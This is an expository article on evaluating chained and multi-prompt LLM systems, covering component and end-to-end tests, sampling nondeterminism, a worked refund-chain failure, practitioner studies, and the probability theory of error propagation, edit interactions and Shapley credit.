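# Evaluating chained and multi-prompt LLM systems

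## Chained prompts and the ways they are tested

A chained system, or chain, is a program that makes several calls to a large language model and uses the output of some calls as input to others. Businesses use chains to answer customers, translate marketing copy, write software and search for information. Evaluating a chain means finding out how well it works and, when it fails, which part to change. This is harder than testing a single prompt because most prompts in a chain use another prompt's output, so changing one can alter the results of the rest.

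### Models, prompts and calls

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, the software around it picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. A prompt is the input that guides the model's output. A model call is one round trip in which a program sends a prompt and gets text back. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the prompt for each call must include any information that call requires, such as details about a customer or an order.

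Programs usually build prompts from a prompt template, a fixed text with gaps for the material that changes. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) gives a short example: "Classify the tweet as positive or negative: {TWEET}". The program inserts each tweet into the gap and sends the result to the model. Templates in real applications are longer. *From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) reproduces one that gives the model the role of a music recommendation system, prescribes an output format that software can read, and has a gap for the listener's request, such as "light music for bedtime".

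The output's format matters because ordinary code often processes it next. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) discusses a prompt that labels a word's part of speech and instructs the model to return only the label. One model mostly complied, but an older one, gpt-3.5, often put "Output:" in front of the label. A program that looks for an exact match in a list of labels would then find none. So a prompt is always tested with a particular model, and changing the model can break the prompt even if nobody has edited it.

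### From one call to a chain

The simplest chain is a sequence, in which each prompt's output fills the gap in the next prompt's template. Customer support is a common use for chains. For example, a hypothetical online shop might handle refund requests with four prompts.

1. The sorting step receives the customer's message and returns its type: unwanted item, faulty item, late delivery or other.
2. The extraction step receives the message, the type and the shop's record of the order. It returns the facts of the case in fixed fields: item, price, delivery date and condition.
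3. The decision step receives the type, the facts, today's date and the refund policy. It returns a decision, an amount and a reason.
4. The reply step receives the decision, the reason and the customer's message, and writes the answer.

Each step passes an intermediate output to the next, and the customer sees only the reply. Between the prompts, ordinary code finds the order number in the message and fetches the record from a database. Code can also check that the extraction step has filled in every field and run the prompt again if it has not. If the policy is long, the program may use retrieval, which means searching the policy and pasting only the relevant passages into the prompt for the decision step.

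Chains also branch and loop. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes the usual patterns. In routing, one call classifies the input and the program sends it to a prompt written for that class; the shop could have one decision prompt for faulty items and another for late deliveries. Several calls can also run in parallel, after which code merges or counts their answers. In a loop, one call drafts a text and another criticises it, and these steps repeat until the draft is good enough or the program reaches a limit.

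Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, cover all these patterns with one notation. They treat the system as a graph, a set of points with arrows between them, in which each point is an operation such as a model call, a search or a call to a tool. Operation *i* computes

*Y<sub>i</sub>* = *f<sub>i</sub>*(*X<sub>i</sub>*; Θ<sub>i</sub>),

where *X<sub>i</sub>* is the input, *Y<sub>i</sub>* the output, and Θ<sub>i</sub> the settings, among them the wording of the prompt. The input *X<sub>i</sub>* consists of the outputs of every operation whose arrow to *i* is active. Whether an arrow is active can depend on the user's query and on the intermediate outputs, so two customers may write to the same program and set off different series of calls.

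In the refund chain, a programmer fixed the order of the steps in advance. An agent is a model that chooses its own next step in a loop. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes one turn of this loop. The program combines the goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved material and a list of available tools into a prompt. The model produces an output, which the program reads as an action, such as a database lookup. The program adds the result to the material for the next prompt, and the loop repeats. A refund agent might look up the order first for one customer and ask a question first for another. This is still a chain, since each call feeds the next, but the steps are chosen only at run time. A multi-agent system has several agents, each with its own prompt, that exchange messages to do one task.

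Lee and colleagues note that writers use the terms "compound AI system", "multi-agent system", "language model pipeline" and "language model program" more or less interchangeably.

### What each kind of test answers

A component test runs one step on fixed inputs, separately from the rest of the chain, to check whether the step handles those inputs correctly. For the decision step, a tester can write sets of facts and pair each with the refund that the policy requires. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, compare component tests to the unit tests that programmers write for single functions, and recommend using component tests alongside tests of the full system.

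An end-to-end test runs the whole system and scores only the final result the user gets. For example, the shop could run the system on old customer messages and compare its refunds with those that experienced staff granted.

Tests of individual prompts and end-to-end tests can give different results. Suppose a customer finds a cracked lid on a new kettle and writes to the shop within a week. The sorting step wrongly labels the message "unwanted item", but the shop also takes back unwanted items in the first weeks, so the customer gets the full refund and the end-to-end test passes. In other cases, all four prompts do well on tidy inputs that a developer wrote, but the chain fails on the messier text that its own steps produce.

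A trace is the record of one run, including the inputs and outputs of every step. Some writers call it a transcript or a trajectory. Engineers often store it as a hierarchy of "spans", which *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes as units of activity such as a model call or a tool call. A trace records what the system did and wrote, which can differ from the state of the world afterwards. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message confirms the booking, though the agent has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

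Code can compare a $40 refund with the right amount. The reply to the customer has no single right wording, so it needs a different kind of grader, and people are slow and expensive. Testers can instead use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output against given criteria. Rudd and colleagues list judges' biases towards long answers, answers in a certain position and their own output, and Anthropic advises checking judges against human graders. In practice, testers combine these methods. For a refund task, Anthropic sketches an evaluation in which code checks that the system verified the customer's identity and processed the refund, while an LLM judge scores whether the reply was sympathetic and clear.

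### Why the same input can give different results

Run the refund chain twice on the same message and the two replies may differ. The main cause is sampling. After the model has computed its scores, the software turns them into probabilities and, in most applications, draws the next token at random in proportion. If *z<sub>i</sub>* is the score of token *i*, its probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*).

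*T* is the temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favours the top scores. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, a support agent has four possible next moves: looking up the order (scored 2.5), escalating to a human (1.35), asking a question (1.0) and denying the request (−1.0).

The agent looks up the order about 87% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2. Over the same range, the chance that it denies the request rises from about 0.1% to about 8%.

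In more than a third of runs at a temperature of 1, the agent does something other than look up the order. A different token in a chat often changes only the phrasing, but in a chain it can change a label or a tool call that every later step works from.

Hosted models often give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result: (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This shifts the scores very slightly. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the shift can change which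 one is chosen, and the text diverges from there.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, shows the size of the effect. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. These routines were slower. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, two versions took 42 and 55 seconds for a job that the standard software finished in 26. Customers of a hosted service cannot normally install them.

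Some services do not offer the temperature setting. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists it among the settings that the model ignores. Other differences come from outside the model, such as when a database changes between runs or the provider updates the model without changing its name.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that LLM judges and regression suites (existing tests that developers rerun after each change) rely on the assumption that the same prompt gives the same output. When outputs vary, a single pass or fail is weak evidence. If a system succeeds on a task in 75% of attempts, it will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). A developer who sees one success before an edit and one failure after it has learned very little about the edit.

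### A refund that went wrong

Under its policy, the shop refunds an unwanted item if the customer asks within 30 days of delivery and has not used it. It refunds a faulty item for a year after delivery, used or not.

On 13 April a customer writes: "I'd like to send back the kettle from order 5521. I only got round to using it on Saturday and there was water all over the worktop. Can I have my money back?" The kettle cost $40 and arrived on 9 March, 35 days earlier. It leaks, so the customer should get the $40. The chain refuses. The trace shows these intermediate outputs:

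| Step | Output in the failed run | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Unwanted item | Faulty item |
| Extraction | Kettle; $40; delivered 9 March; used once | Kettle; $40; delivered 9 March; used once, leaks |
| Decision | Refuse; $0; used, and past 30 days | Refund; $40; faulty, within one year |
| Reply | A polite refusal that cites the 30-day limit | A message that confirms the refund |

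An end-to-end test would mark this run as a failure without identifying the cause. The decision step correctly applied the policy when it refused, because its input described an unwanted, used item 35 days after delivery. It would pass a component test on the same input, even though the refusal first appears there.

That leaves the sorting and extraction steps. The sorting step treated "send back" as a change of mind. The extraction step received the whole message but left out the water leak. The wrong label may have caused the omission, because all that matters about an unwanted item's condition is whether the customer has used it. Or the extraction prompt might have left out the leak under any label.

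It is also unclear which repair would work. If only the label were corrected, the decision step would receive a "faulty item" with no fault in its recorded facts, and it might refund the $40 or refuse. Correcting only the facts would give it an item labeled "unwanted" with a leak on record. A better template for the reply step might have made it flag the contradiction, since its input included the customer's message. Because of sampling, a second run of the unchanged chain might also sort the message correctly and pay the refund.

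Anyone who wants to repair the chain has two questions to answer. Which prompt caused the result? And what tests would show it?

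## What builders of chained systems report

Researchers have watched people build chains, interviewed them and searched their code for signs of problems. A single well-described case can show that one prompt can degrade the output of another, and these accounts also describe how developers look for the cause. They don't reliably show how often this happens or how much harm it does, because the cases were not a random sample and the harm was rarely measured.

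### Steps as unit tests

In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2022) gave ready-made chains to 20 employees of a large software company, among them designers, linguists and data analysts. Half had never written a prompt. Each did one task twice, once with a chain and once in a plain text box connected to the same model. Some turned blunt feedback on a presentation into a friendly review with suggestions. Others made English–French flashcards for a trip to Paris. The flashcard chain listed situations a traveller might meet, wrote English sentences for each, and translated them.

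The chain showed every intermediate output and let people edit it. Participants began to treat the steps as "unit tests", as Wu and colleagues call them, tracing a fault in the final result to the step where it started. In the flashcard task, for example, the first step sometimes listed topics such as education that had little to do with travel, and participants deleted them before the next step wrote sentences about them. People also compared parallel branches. One noticed that the situation "accommodation" led to more useful sentences than "topics related to public transportation", which suggested shortening the second to "public transportation".

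Two raters who did not know which interface had produced which result preferred the chain's version in 85% and 80% of the pairs. This compares a chain with a single prompt, so it does not show whether inspecting steps finds faults better than another method would. No one checked whether participants had blamed the right step. Their unit tests were also looser than component tests on fixed inputs, because a person glanced at one output and decided whether it looked right. Four of the 20 participants could see each step clearly but had lost track of how changing one would affect the final result.

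### Building a chain from nothing

The researchers in that study designed the chains themselves, but Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *PromptChainer*, studied people who design their own. They worked for three months with two software engineers and three designers, who first built chains without special tools and then tried early versions of a visual editor. These sessions revealed three problems.

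The first was converting data between steps. A model returns plain text, while the next step may need a list or a single item. In a music chatbot from the study, one prompt returned artists as "1) Garth Brooks 2) George Strait", and code had to split this text before later steps could handle the artists one at a time.

The group also found that editing a prompt can change the type of its output. A function in ordinary code usually has a declared return type, which a programmer can keep while rewriting the function's body, but a prompt has no such guarantee. An edit meant to improve the content may turn short phrases into a numbered list and break a later step that expects a phrase. In the refund chain, a developer might add a line asking the sorting step to consider signs of a fault, and the model might then return "Faulty item, because it leaks" instead of "Faulty item". A person would probably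 prefer the new answer, but code that expects one of the four labels would reject it. This failure is like the one caused by the "Output:" prefix from gpt-3.5, except that it comes from an attempted improvement.

The remaining problem was cascading errors, in which one step's bad output becomes the next step's input, as with the leaking kettle.

The finished editor, PromptChainer, draws the chain as boxes joined by lines and has three debugging aids. A testing block runs one box on its own, using inputs that the user types in. A full run logs the output of every box. A breakpoint pauses the run so that the user can edit one box's output before it goes to the next. With a breakpoint, the shop could change "unwanted item" to "faulty item" by hand, then resume the run to see whether the extraction step now records the leak.

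Wu and colleagues then asked three designers and one developer, all at Google, to build chains for tasks they chose themselves. Each drafted the prompts in advance and spent an hour with the editor. The chains averaged 5.5 boxes, some of them prompts and some ordinary code. All four started debugging by running the whole chain, looked through the intermediate outputs for the box that seemed to be at fault, and then worked on that box. One liked the breakpoint because it left the chain intact. Another used the testing block to avoid running earlier boxes on many inputs.

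Most of them also substantially changed the prompts they had brought, although they had already worked hard on these. Wu and colleagues suspect that seeing the boxes affect each other changed what people expected of each one.

### "The End The End The End"

The best example comes from the participant who built a story writer. One prompt produced an outline, a second wrote a paragraph for each point, and a final step merged the paragraphs. To make the story close with "The End", the participant changed the outline prompt so that those words were the last point. The paragraph prompt expanded them like any other point, into a paragraph that read "The End The End The End."

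The outline ended as the participant wanted, and the second prompt expanded the point it received. The outline prompt would have passed a component test, and so would the paragraph prompt if tested on the kind of outline it had been getting until then. The fault lay in how the prompts worked together. With some help from the study's staff, the participant fixed it without rewording either prompt, by taking the line out of the outline and having a piece of code add "The End" after the merge.

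The same chain also lost coherence. It wrote each paragraph in a separate call, so no call could use the text of the others. The story was about Morris, who hates eating flies, but its last sentence hinted that nothing tasted as good as flies. A judge that scored paragraphs one at a time would miss this contradiction, because each paragraph could be good on its own. Someone in the earlier three-month group had a similar problem and added an input to carry previous outputs forward. That helps, but it also lets an error in the first paragraph reach the last.

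Cases like these are convincing because a reader can see the mechanism in the text. But they come from four people, in one session each, and from LaMDA, a model about as capable as GPT-3. A current model might well recognise "The End" as a closing line and leave it alone. A better model might not prevent the problem with the flies, because when two calls run in parallel and their shared input leaves a detail open, even an excellent model can fill it in differently in each call.

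### What experienced developers say

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, interviewed 20 developers for 45 minutes each about the most recent prompt they had built into software. Eight worked at large technology companies and six in academia; the others worked at start-ups, on open-source projects, as freelancers or on a personal project. The typical participant had written about ten such prompts. Half were working on chained prompts or agents, and half on single prompts.

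Four developers said that their prompts broke when combined and needed considerable changes to work together. One, an engineer at a large company, said that two changes that do well separately can merge "and become a terrible experience for unexplainable reasons". This had changed how she and her colleagues divided their work, and she felt rushed to get her own changes in first because whoever came second had to sort out the combination. If her description is right, her team could have tested and approved each change separately and still shipped something worse than what they started with.

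Changing models or model versions also broke systems. One developer recalled that a minor version change "broke almost everything" and forced the team to rewrite many prompts. Another used pattern-matching code to read the model's output, and the code stopped working when a different model used another format.

The engineer who described the bad merge also missed having breakpoints, as in ordinary programming, and said there was "no such mechanism for prompts". PromptChainer had offered breakpoints two years earlier, but those stop the run between prompts. They can help developers find the first prompt that goes wrong, but not which sentence in it is responsible. Six of the 20 developers described trying more or less random changes until the output improved.

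On testing, Liang and colleagues report that:

- ten developers tested several parts together and four tested parts separately, with some doing both;
- thirteen judged outputs by reading them, and nine ran automated tests on larger sets;
- one tried a prompt by hand on three or four examples, then ran 50 to 100 cases once a proper test was in place;
- one reckoned that about a tenth of failed tests were the LLM judge's mistake.

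One developer saved money by holding back small edits and evaluating several at once. If the score drops, however, a developer who does this can't tell which edit was responsible. A good edit and a bad one can also cancel out, in which case the developer sees no change and keeps both.

Four of the 20 participants reported breakage, but this can't be read as a rate of 20% because Liang and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and looked for variety. That approach is sensible for finding out what kinds of trouble exist but unsuitable for measuring how common each kind is. Developers who never mentioned breakage may also have just talked about something else.

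### Admitted and silent debt

Programmers call a shortcut that saves time now but creates more work later "technical debt". They often admit to it in code comments that begin with "TODO" or "FIXME". Aljohani and Do (2025), in *PromptDebt*, looked for such admissions in 93,142 Python files from public repositories in a dataset of software that uses language models. After removing duplicates, licence texts and the like, they had 340,840 comments. An automatic detector and a keyword search found 6,042 in which programmers admitted debt, and two people sorted a sample of 998 by hand.

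Of these, 66 concerned prompts, more than any other category specific to language models. Settings such as temperature accounted for 45, frameworks for connecting prompts 43, cost 21, and fine-tuning or missing examples 6. Most of the sample was ordinary technical debt, not specific to language models.

Several comments apply directly to chains. One reads "TODO: Turn response to JSON", a structured format that code can read reliably. Another is a reminder to start using a ready-made tool to parse the model's output. In both cases, the developer knew that the model was returning free text where later code would work better with fixed fields, but put off the fix. PromptChainer's second problem would occur at these points.

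The study has a large sample of files, but its 6.6% is a share of admitted debt and cannot be converted into a share of prompts or programs that go wrong. Aljohani and Do did not run the software, so a comment may mark a serious fault or a passing thought. They also did not count how many of the files belonged to chains, and their dataset dates from January 2024. Prompt debt has still caught on as a category. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (2026), a literature review, lists it among the new kinds of debt in both academic papers and practitioners' writing.

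Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, argues that such counts miss most of the problem because developers can admit only the faults they have noticed. If nobody has written down what a prompt should do, there is no standard for calling an output a failure, and if nobody reruns tests after an edit, a loss of quality goes unnoticed. Dingler calls the result silent debt and expects it to surface in production. The problem is made worse because every run of a prompt test costs money, while trying a new wording by hand is nearly free.

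Dingler also argues that the properties people care about in a chain, which are its end-to-end success rate, its worst-case latency, and its robustness to hostile input or a new model version, belong to the whole system and aren't visible in any individual prompt. That is right about end-to-end success, as "The End" illustrates, but too strong for the rest. In a sample report in Dingler's appendix, a single prompt for summarising support tickets agrees with a scoring guide 97.4% of the time on one model version and 91.2% on the next, so a component test can catch a problem with a new model version. The claim that silent debt outweighs admitted debt is also plausible, but Dingler doesn't estimate how much silent debt there is.

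The essay does include a recent example of a malformed intermediate output. Dingler used one model call to rewrite the instruction that another call used to grade support tickets by urgency. Both calls ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model. The original instruction got six of eight tickets right, and the winning rewrite got seven. But the new instruction contained some of the rewriting call's reasoning and broke off in the middle of a guideline. No code checked the text before passing it on, so the defects went into every later run. Anyone who looked only at the final score would have seen a one-ticket improvement.

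### How teams test deployed systems

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes the company's Research feature, which uses several Claude agents to search the web and a user's documents. The agents change course according to what they find, so two runs can take different routes to an equally good answer. Evaluators therefore can't test the system by comparing each step with a fixed list of correct ones.

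Anthropic's team started with about 20 queries and advises others to start small too, because early changes tend to have large effects. It gives the example of a prompt edit that raises the success rate from 30% to 80%. On 20 queries, that would be an increase from 6 successes to 16, which is unlikely to be due to chance. An increase from 75% to 80% would be only one more success, which could be due to chance. A set of this size is therefore more useful in the first weeks of a project than later.

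The team used an LLM judge to score results and human testers to find what the judge missed. The testers noticed that early agents favoured content farms, sites written to rank high in search results, over more authoritative sources, a finding the programmer Simon Willison highlighted in a 2025 blog post about the account. A grader that checks only final answers could easily miss this fault in an intermediate step, because an answer built on weak sources can read well. The account is one company's description of its own product, and it includes no comparison with a team that tested differently.

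For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams across different companies and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They based their main results on the interviews and on 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Like the refund chain, 16 of the 20 systems in the interviews followed a workflow that developers had laid out in advance, in some cases with more than 20 subtasks.

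Only 31 respondents answered the question about testing, and they could give several answers. Among them, 74% relied on people to check outputs, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used fixed rules. Of the 20 teams, 15 had no benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which some users get the old version and some the new. An A/B test evaluates the system end to end on live traffic, so if the new version differs in two prompts, the test measures their combined effect but not how much each contributed.

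Some systems were hard to evaluate because feedback came late. One system prepares requests for insurance approval in a fixed order: it looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks. Its mistakes may become clear only long after the run, when an approval is delayed or money is lost. Teams in regulated fields also had no public data to test on, and some spent months collecting and labelling their own.

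Many teams limit how far an error can spread. In the survey, 68% of deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Some teams also have a judge score its confidence in each response, send the doubtful ones to experts, and have people check a random sample of the rest. The random sample is the most valuable of these checks because it can reveal errors the judge missed.

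The percentages describe teams that agreed to take part, many of them from the researchers' own networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading them as fixed rates. The percentages also describe who or what does the grading, so they can't be used to work out how many teams test individual steps and how many test only the final output.

### Do better models make the problem go away?

Liang and colleagues expect prompts to become less fragile as models improve, but they think the ambiguity of natural language will continue to make faults hard to locate. Dingler, however, argues that better models lead people to build more ambitious systems, in which prompts have more chances to affect each other. The survey gives this argument mixed support. Research prototypes ran for many more steps than deployed systems, but teams with real users deliberately kept theirs short, giving up capability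 to gain control.

Switching to a better model can also make a system worse at first, because developers have fitted everything else to the old one. Dingler cites a comparison in which the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was right 84% of the time on a task and the June version only 51%. Changes in formatting also meant that code the model wrote no longer ran without editing. By 2025 the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed were using much stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3 (both since superseded), but they still had this problem. Some kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade could break a workflow whose prompts, tests and surrounding code all depended on the old model's behaviour. The interviews give no figure for how much performance fell after an upgrade.

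## Why prompts in a chain interact, in theory

The outline that ended in "The End The End The End" is one case from one session. Basic probability theory explains why any chain can produce such cases and why component tests can miss them.

### A chain as a composition of random functions

Because of sampling, a step turns each input into a probability distribution over possible outputs, and every run draws one of them. Take a chain of two steps. The first receives the user's input *x* and draws an intermediate output *h* with probability *P*<sub>1</sub>(*h* | *x*). The second receives *x* and *h* and draws the final output *y* with probability *P*<sub>2</sub>(*y* | *x*, *h*). The probability of a given final output is a sum over every text that the first step might have written:

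*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>h</sub> *P*<sub>2</sub>(*y* | *x*, *h*) *P*<sub>1</sub>(*h* | *x*).

*Joint Prompt Optimization of Stacked LLMs using Variational Inference* (2023) gives this formula for two stacked prompts. The wording of the first prompt determines *P*<sub>1</sub>, and that of the second determines *P*<sub>2</sub>. Because the formula multiplies them, the best wording for one prompt generally depends on the wording of the other, so finding the best pair requires searching over both together.

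To get from outputs to scores, let *q*(*x*, *h*) be the probability that step 2 produces a right answer when it receives *x* and *h*. The chain's success rate is the average of

Σ<sub>h</sub> *P*<sub>1</sub>(*h* | *x*) *q*(*x*, *h*)

over the inputs that users send. A component test of step 2 also averages *q*, but over pairs of *x* and *h* that a tester chose. So the test measures step 2 on the tester's inputs, while in use the step receives whatever step 1 produces.

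Suppose the refund chain's decision prompt gives the right refund in 95% of cases when the facts are complete, and in 50% when the item's condition is missing. The tester writes cases with complete facts, so the component test shows 95%. In use, the extraction step omits the condition in 20% of cases, so the decision step's success rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. A developer then rewords the extraction prompt to get delivery dates right more often, but the new wording causes the step to omit the condition in 40% of cases. The decision step's success rate falls to 77%, although its prompt is unchanged and its component test still shows 95%.

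The gap between the two averages cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two sets of inputs, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any group of inputs. Before the edit, 20% of real records were of a kind that the test lacked, so the component test could be wrong by at most 20 points, and it was wrong by 9.

In *QUIVER*, Nilayam and Nayak (2026) turn this argument into a requirement for component tests, which they call distribution faithfulness. It requires test inputs to be distributed almost as they are in production. They define closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if production contains any input that the test set could never contain. Nobody can compute this divergence exactly for free text, so they instead compared the outputs in recorded runs with the expected outputs in the test data, field by field.

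In one company's question-answering system, this comparison uncovered outdated test data. Someone had raised the number of retrieved passages from 10 to 20 without updating the expected outputs, which then covered at most half of what the system retrieved. End-to-end tests had not revealed the problem. Component tests would have shown lower scores for three steps, as if the steps had got worse.

### Multiplying success rates

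People often estimate a chain's success rate by multiplying the rates of its steps. Five steps at 95% give 0.95<sup>5</sup> = 0.77. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out the conditions for this rule. If each of *N* steps fails with probability ε, independently of the others, and the final answer is right only when every step is right, the success rate is

(1 − ε)<sup>*N*</sup> ≤ *e*<sup>−ε*N*</sup>.

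At a 1% error rate, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time and a chain of 1,000 steps almost never.

Some tasks come close to meeting the conditions, though few business chains do. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The right move at each step is known in advance, and so is the input to each step if all the earlier moves were right. A component test can therefore use exactly the inputs that the step will receive. The error rate per step also stayed very stable as the puzzle grew.

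The rule is too pessimistic when a later step can repair an earlier mistake. Let *p* be the rate at which step 1 is right, *a* the rate at which step 2 succeeds after a right intermediate output, and *r* the rate at which it succeeds after a wrong one. Then

success = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

Multiplying *p* by *a* assumes that *r* is zero. With *p* and *a* both at 90%, the product is 81%. If step 2 rescues 40% of step 1's errors, success is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 85%. The decision step in the refund chain could rescue errors if it also received the customer's message, which might mention a leak that the extraction step left out.

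Shared causes also make the rule too pessimistic. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two steps whose success depends on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying their rates gives 1/4, but both succeed together half the time. In a real chain, a confusing customer message could similarly make several steps fail at once. The product is exact only if each rate after the first is the step's success rate when all earlier steps have succeeded.

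The rule can also overestimate how often a chain succeeds. Suppose that a chain succeeds only if every step does its own job, and that the steps' success rates come from real runs. The overestimate is largest when the failures never coincide, so that each one ruins a different run. Two steps at 90% then succeed together in 80% of runs, and five at 95% in 75%. The products are 81% and 77%, so in these two cases the rule overestimates by only a point or two. The gap can be wider when the steps are less reliable. Five steps at 90% could succeed together in as few as 50% of runs, while the product is 59%.

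Testing components on clean inputs also leads to overestimates. Suppose each of two steps scores 90% on the tester's examples, but step 2 scores only 80% on step 1's correct outputs. If step 2 never recovers from a step 1 error, the chain succeeds 72% of the time, not the 81% that the test scores imply. Retries can also succeed less often than a step's overall success rate suggests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats the product of step success rates only as a baseline and cites an older finding that GPT-4's edits succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit.

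### Steps that correct and corrupt

Many chains include a step that reviews or revises an earlier answer. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, scores the answer before and after such a step by the same rule. The correction rate *c* is the share of wrong answers that the step makes right, and the corruption rate γ is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If the success rate is *p*<sub>0</sub> before the step and *p*<sub>1</sub> after it,

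*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub> = (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)*c* − *p*<sub>0</sub>γ.

This is the formula for rescues in another form, with *r* = *c* and *a* = 1 − γ. It shows that the value of a reviewing step depends on how accurate the earlier steps are. A reviewer that corrects 40% of wrong answers and corrupts 5% of right ones raises a success rate of 75% to about 81%. The same reviewer lowers a success rate of 95% to about 92%, because there are few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil. A developer who improves the first prompt may therefore need to remove a reviewer that used to help.

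Reitich's experiments show how much the two rates can vary. Llama 3.2 answered 500 arithmetic problems, then answered them again after reading solutions by Mistral, another small open model. Llama corrected 32 wrong answers and corrupted 114 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 and corrupted 10, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. The rates apply only to a particular step with particular inputs, so a tester who changes either has to measure them again.

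Reitich also tested whether rates for successive steps combine. In a chain of three models, Mistral answered, then answered again after seeing Llama's solution, and Qwen 2.5 checked and corrected the result. Combining the rates assumes that Qwen's result depends only on whether the answer it receives is right, not on the earlier steps. When Reitich estimated all the rates on the same problems, the combined rates differed from the directly measured ones by 0.02 to 0.06 on average, and by up to 0.13 for some kinds of problem. On new problems, predictions that used one set of rates for all kinds overestimated the final accuracy on pairs of linear equations by 12 points. Using separate rates for each kind reduced this error to 2 points. Step measurements can therefore combine fairly well, but a change in the mix of tasks can make the prediction inaccurate.

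### Measuring an interaction

Imagine that the shop has rewritten two prompts in the refund chain. The new extraction prompt records faults in a field of their own, where the old one put them under "condition". The new decision prompt looks for faults in that field. The shop tests all four combinations on old cases, with these invented results:

| Extraction prompt | Decision prompt | Correct refunds |
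|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 80% |
| New | Old | 74% |
| Old | New | 79% |
| New | New | 90% |

The new extraction prompt lowers the score by 6 points when used with the old decision prompt, because the decision step doesn't use the new field. The new decision prompt alone lowers the score by 1 point because the field it relies on doesn't exist. Together, the two new prompts raise the score by 10 points. A developer who tests one edit at a time and keeps only edits that raise the score rejects both and stays at 80%.

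Write *v* for the score of a combination, *A* for the extraction edit and *B* for the decision edit. The interaction is

*v*(both) − *v*(*A*) − *v*(*B*) + *v*(neither) = 90 − 74 − 79 + 80 = +17 points.

The interaction is how much the effect of one edit changes when the other is present. The extraction edit changes the score by −6 points with the old decision prompt and +11 with the new one, a difference of 17. The decision edit's effect also rises by 17 points, from −1 with the old extraction prompt to +16 with the new one. If the edits did not interact, their effects would add up, and the chain with both would score 80 − 6 − 1 = 73%.

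A negative interaction can instead make two good edits harmful together. Suppose each edit alone raises the score from 80% to 85%, but the chain with both scores 77%. The interaction is −13 points, and a team that approves each edit separately ships a worse product. The engineer whose good changes merged into "a terrible experience" described such a case.

Prompts can show a small interaction in percentage points even when neither affects the other's work. If a chain needs two independent steps to both be right, and each is right 80% of the time, the chain succeeds 64% of the time. Improving one step to 90% raises that to 72%, and improving both raises it to 81%. The interaction is +1 point because success rates multiply. An interaction of 17 points needs another explanation, such as the new field.

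### Dividing the credit

The pair of edits gained 10 points, but how much of that is due to each? The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out the gains of cooperation, is a component's average contribution over all the orders in which components could be added. Here the components are the two edits, and there are two orders:

| Order | Extraction edit adds | Decision edit adds |
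|---|---|---|
| Extraction first | 74 − 80 = −6 | 90 − 74 = +16 |
| Decision first | 90 − 79 = +11 | 79 − 80 = −1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +2.5 | +7.5 |

The values always add up to the total gain, here 10 points. With two edits, each receives its effect alone plus half the interaction: −6 + 8.5 = 2.5 and −1 + 8.5 = 7.5. For *m* edits, the value of edit *i* is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

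where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other edits, including the empty set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the edits in *S* come before *i*.

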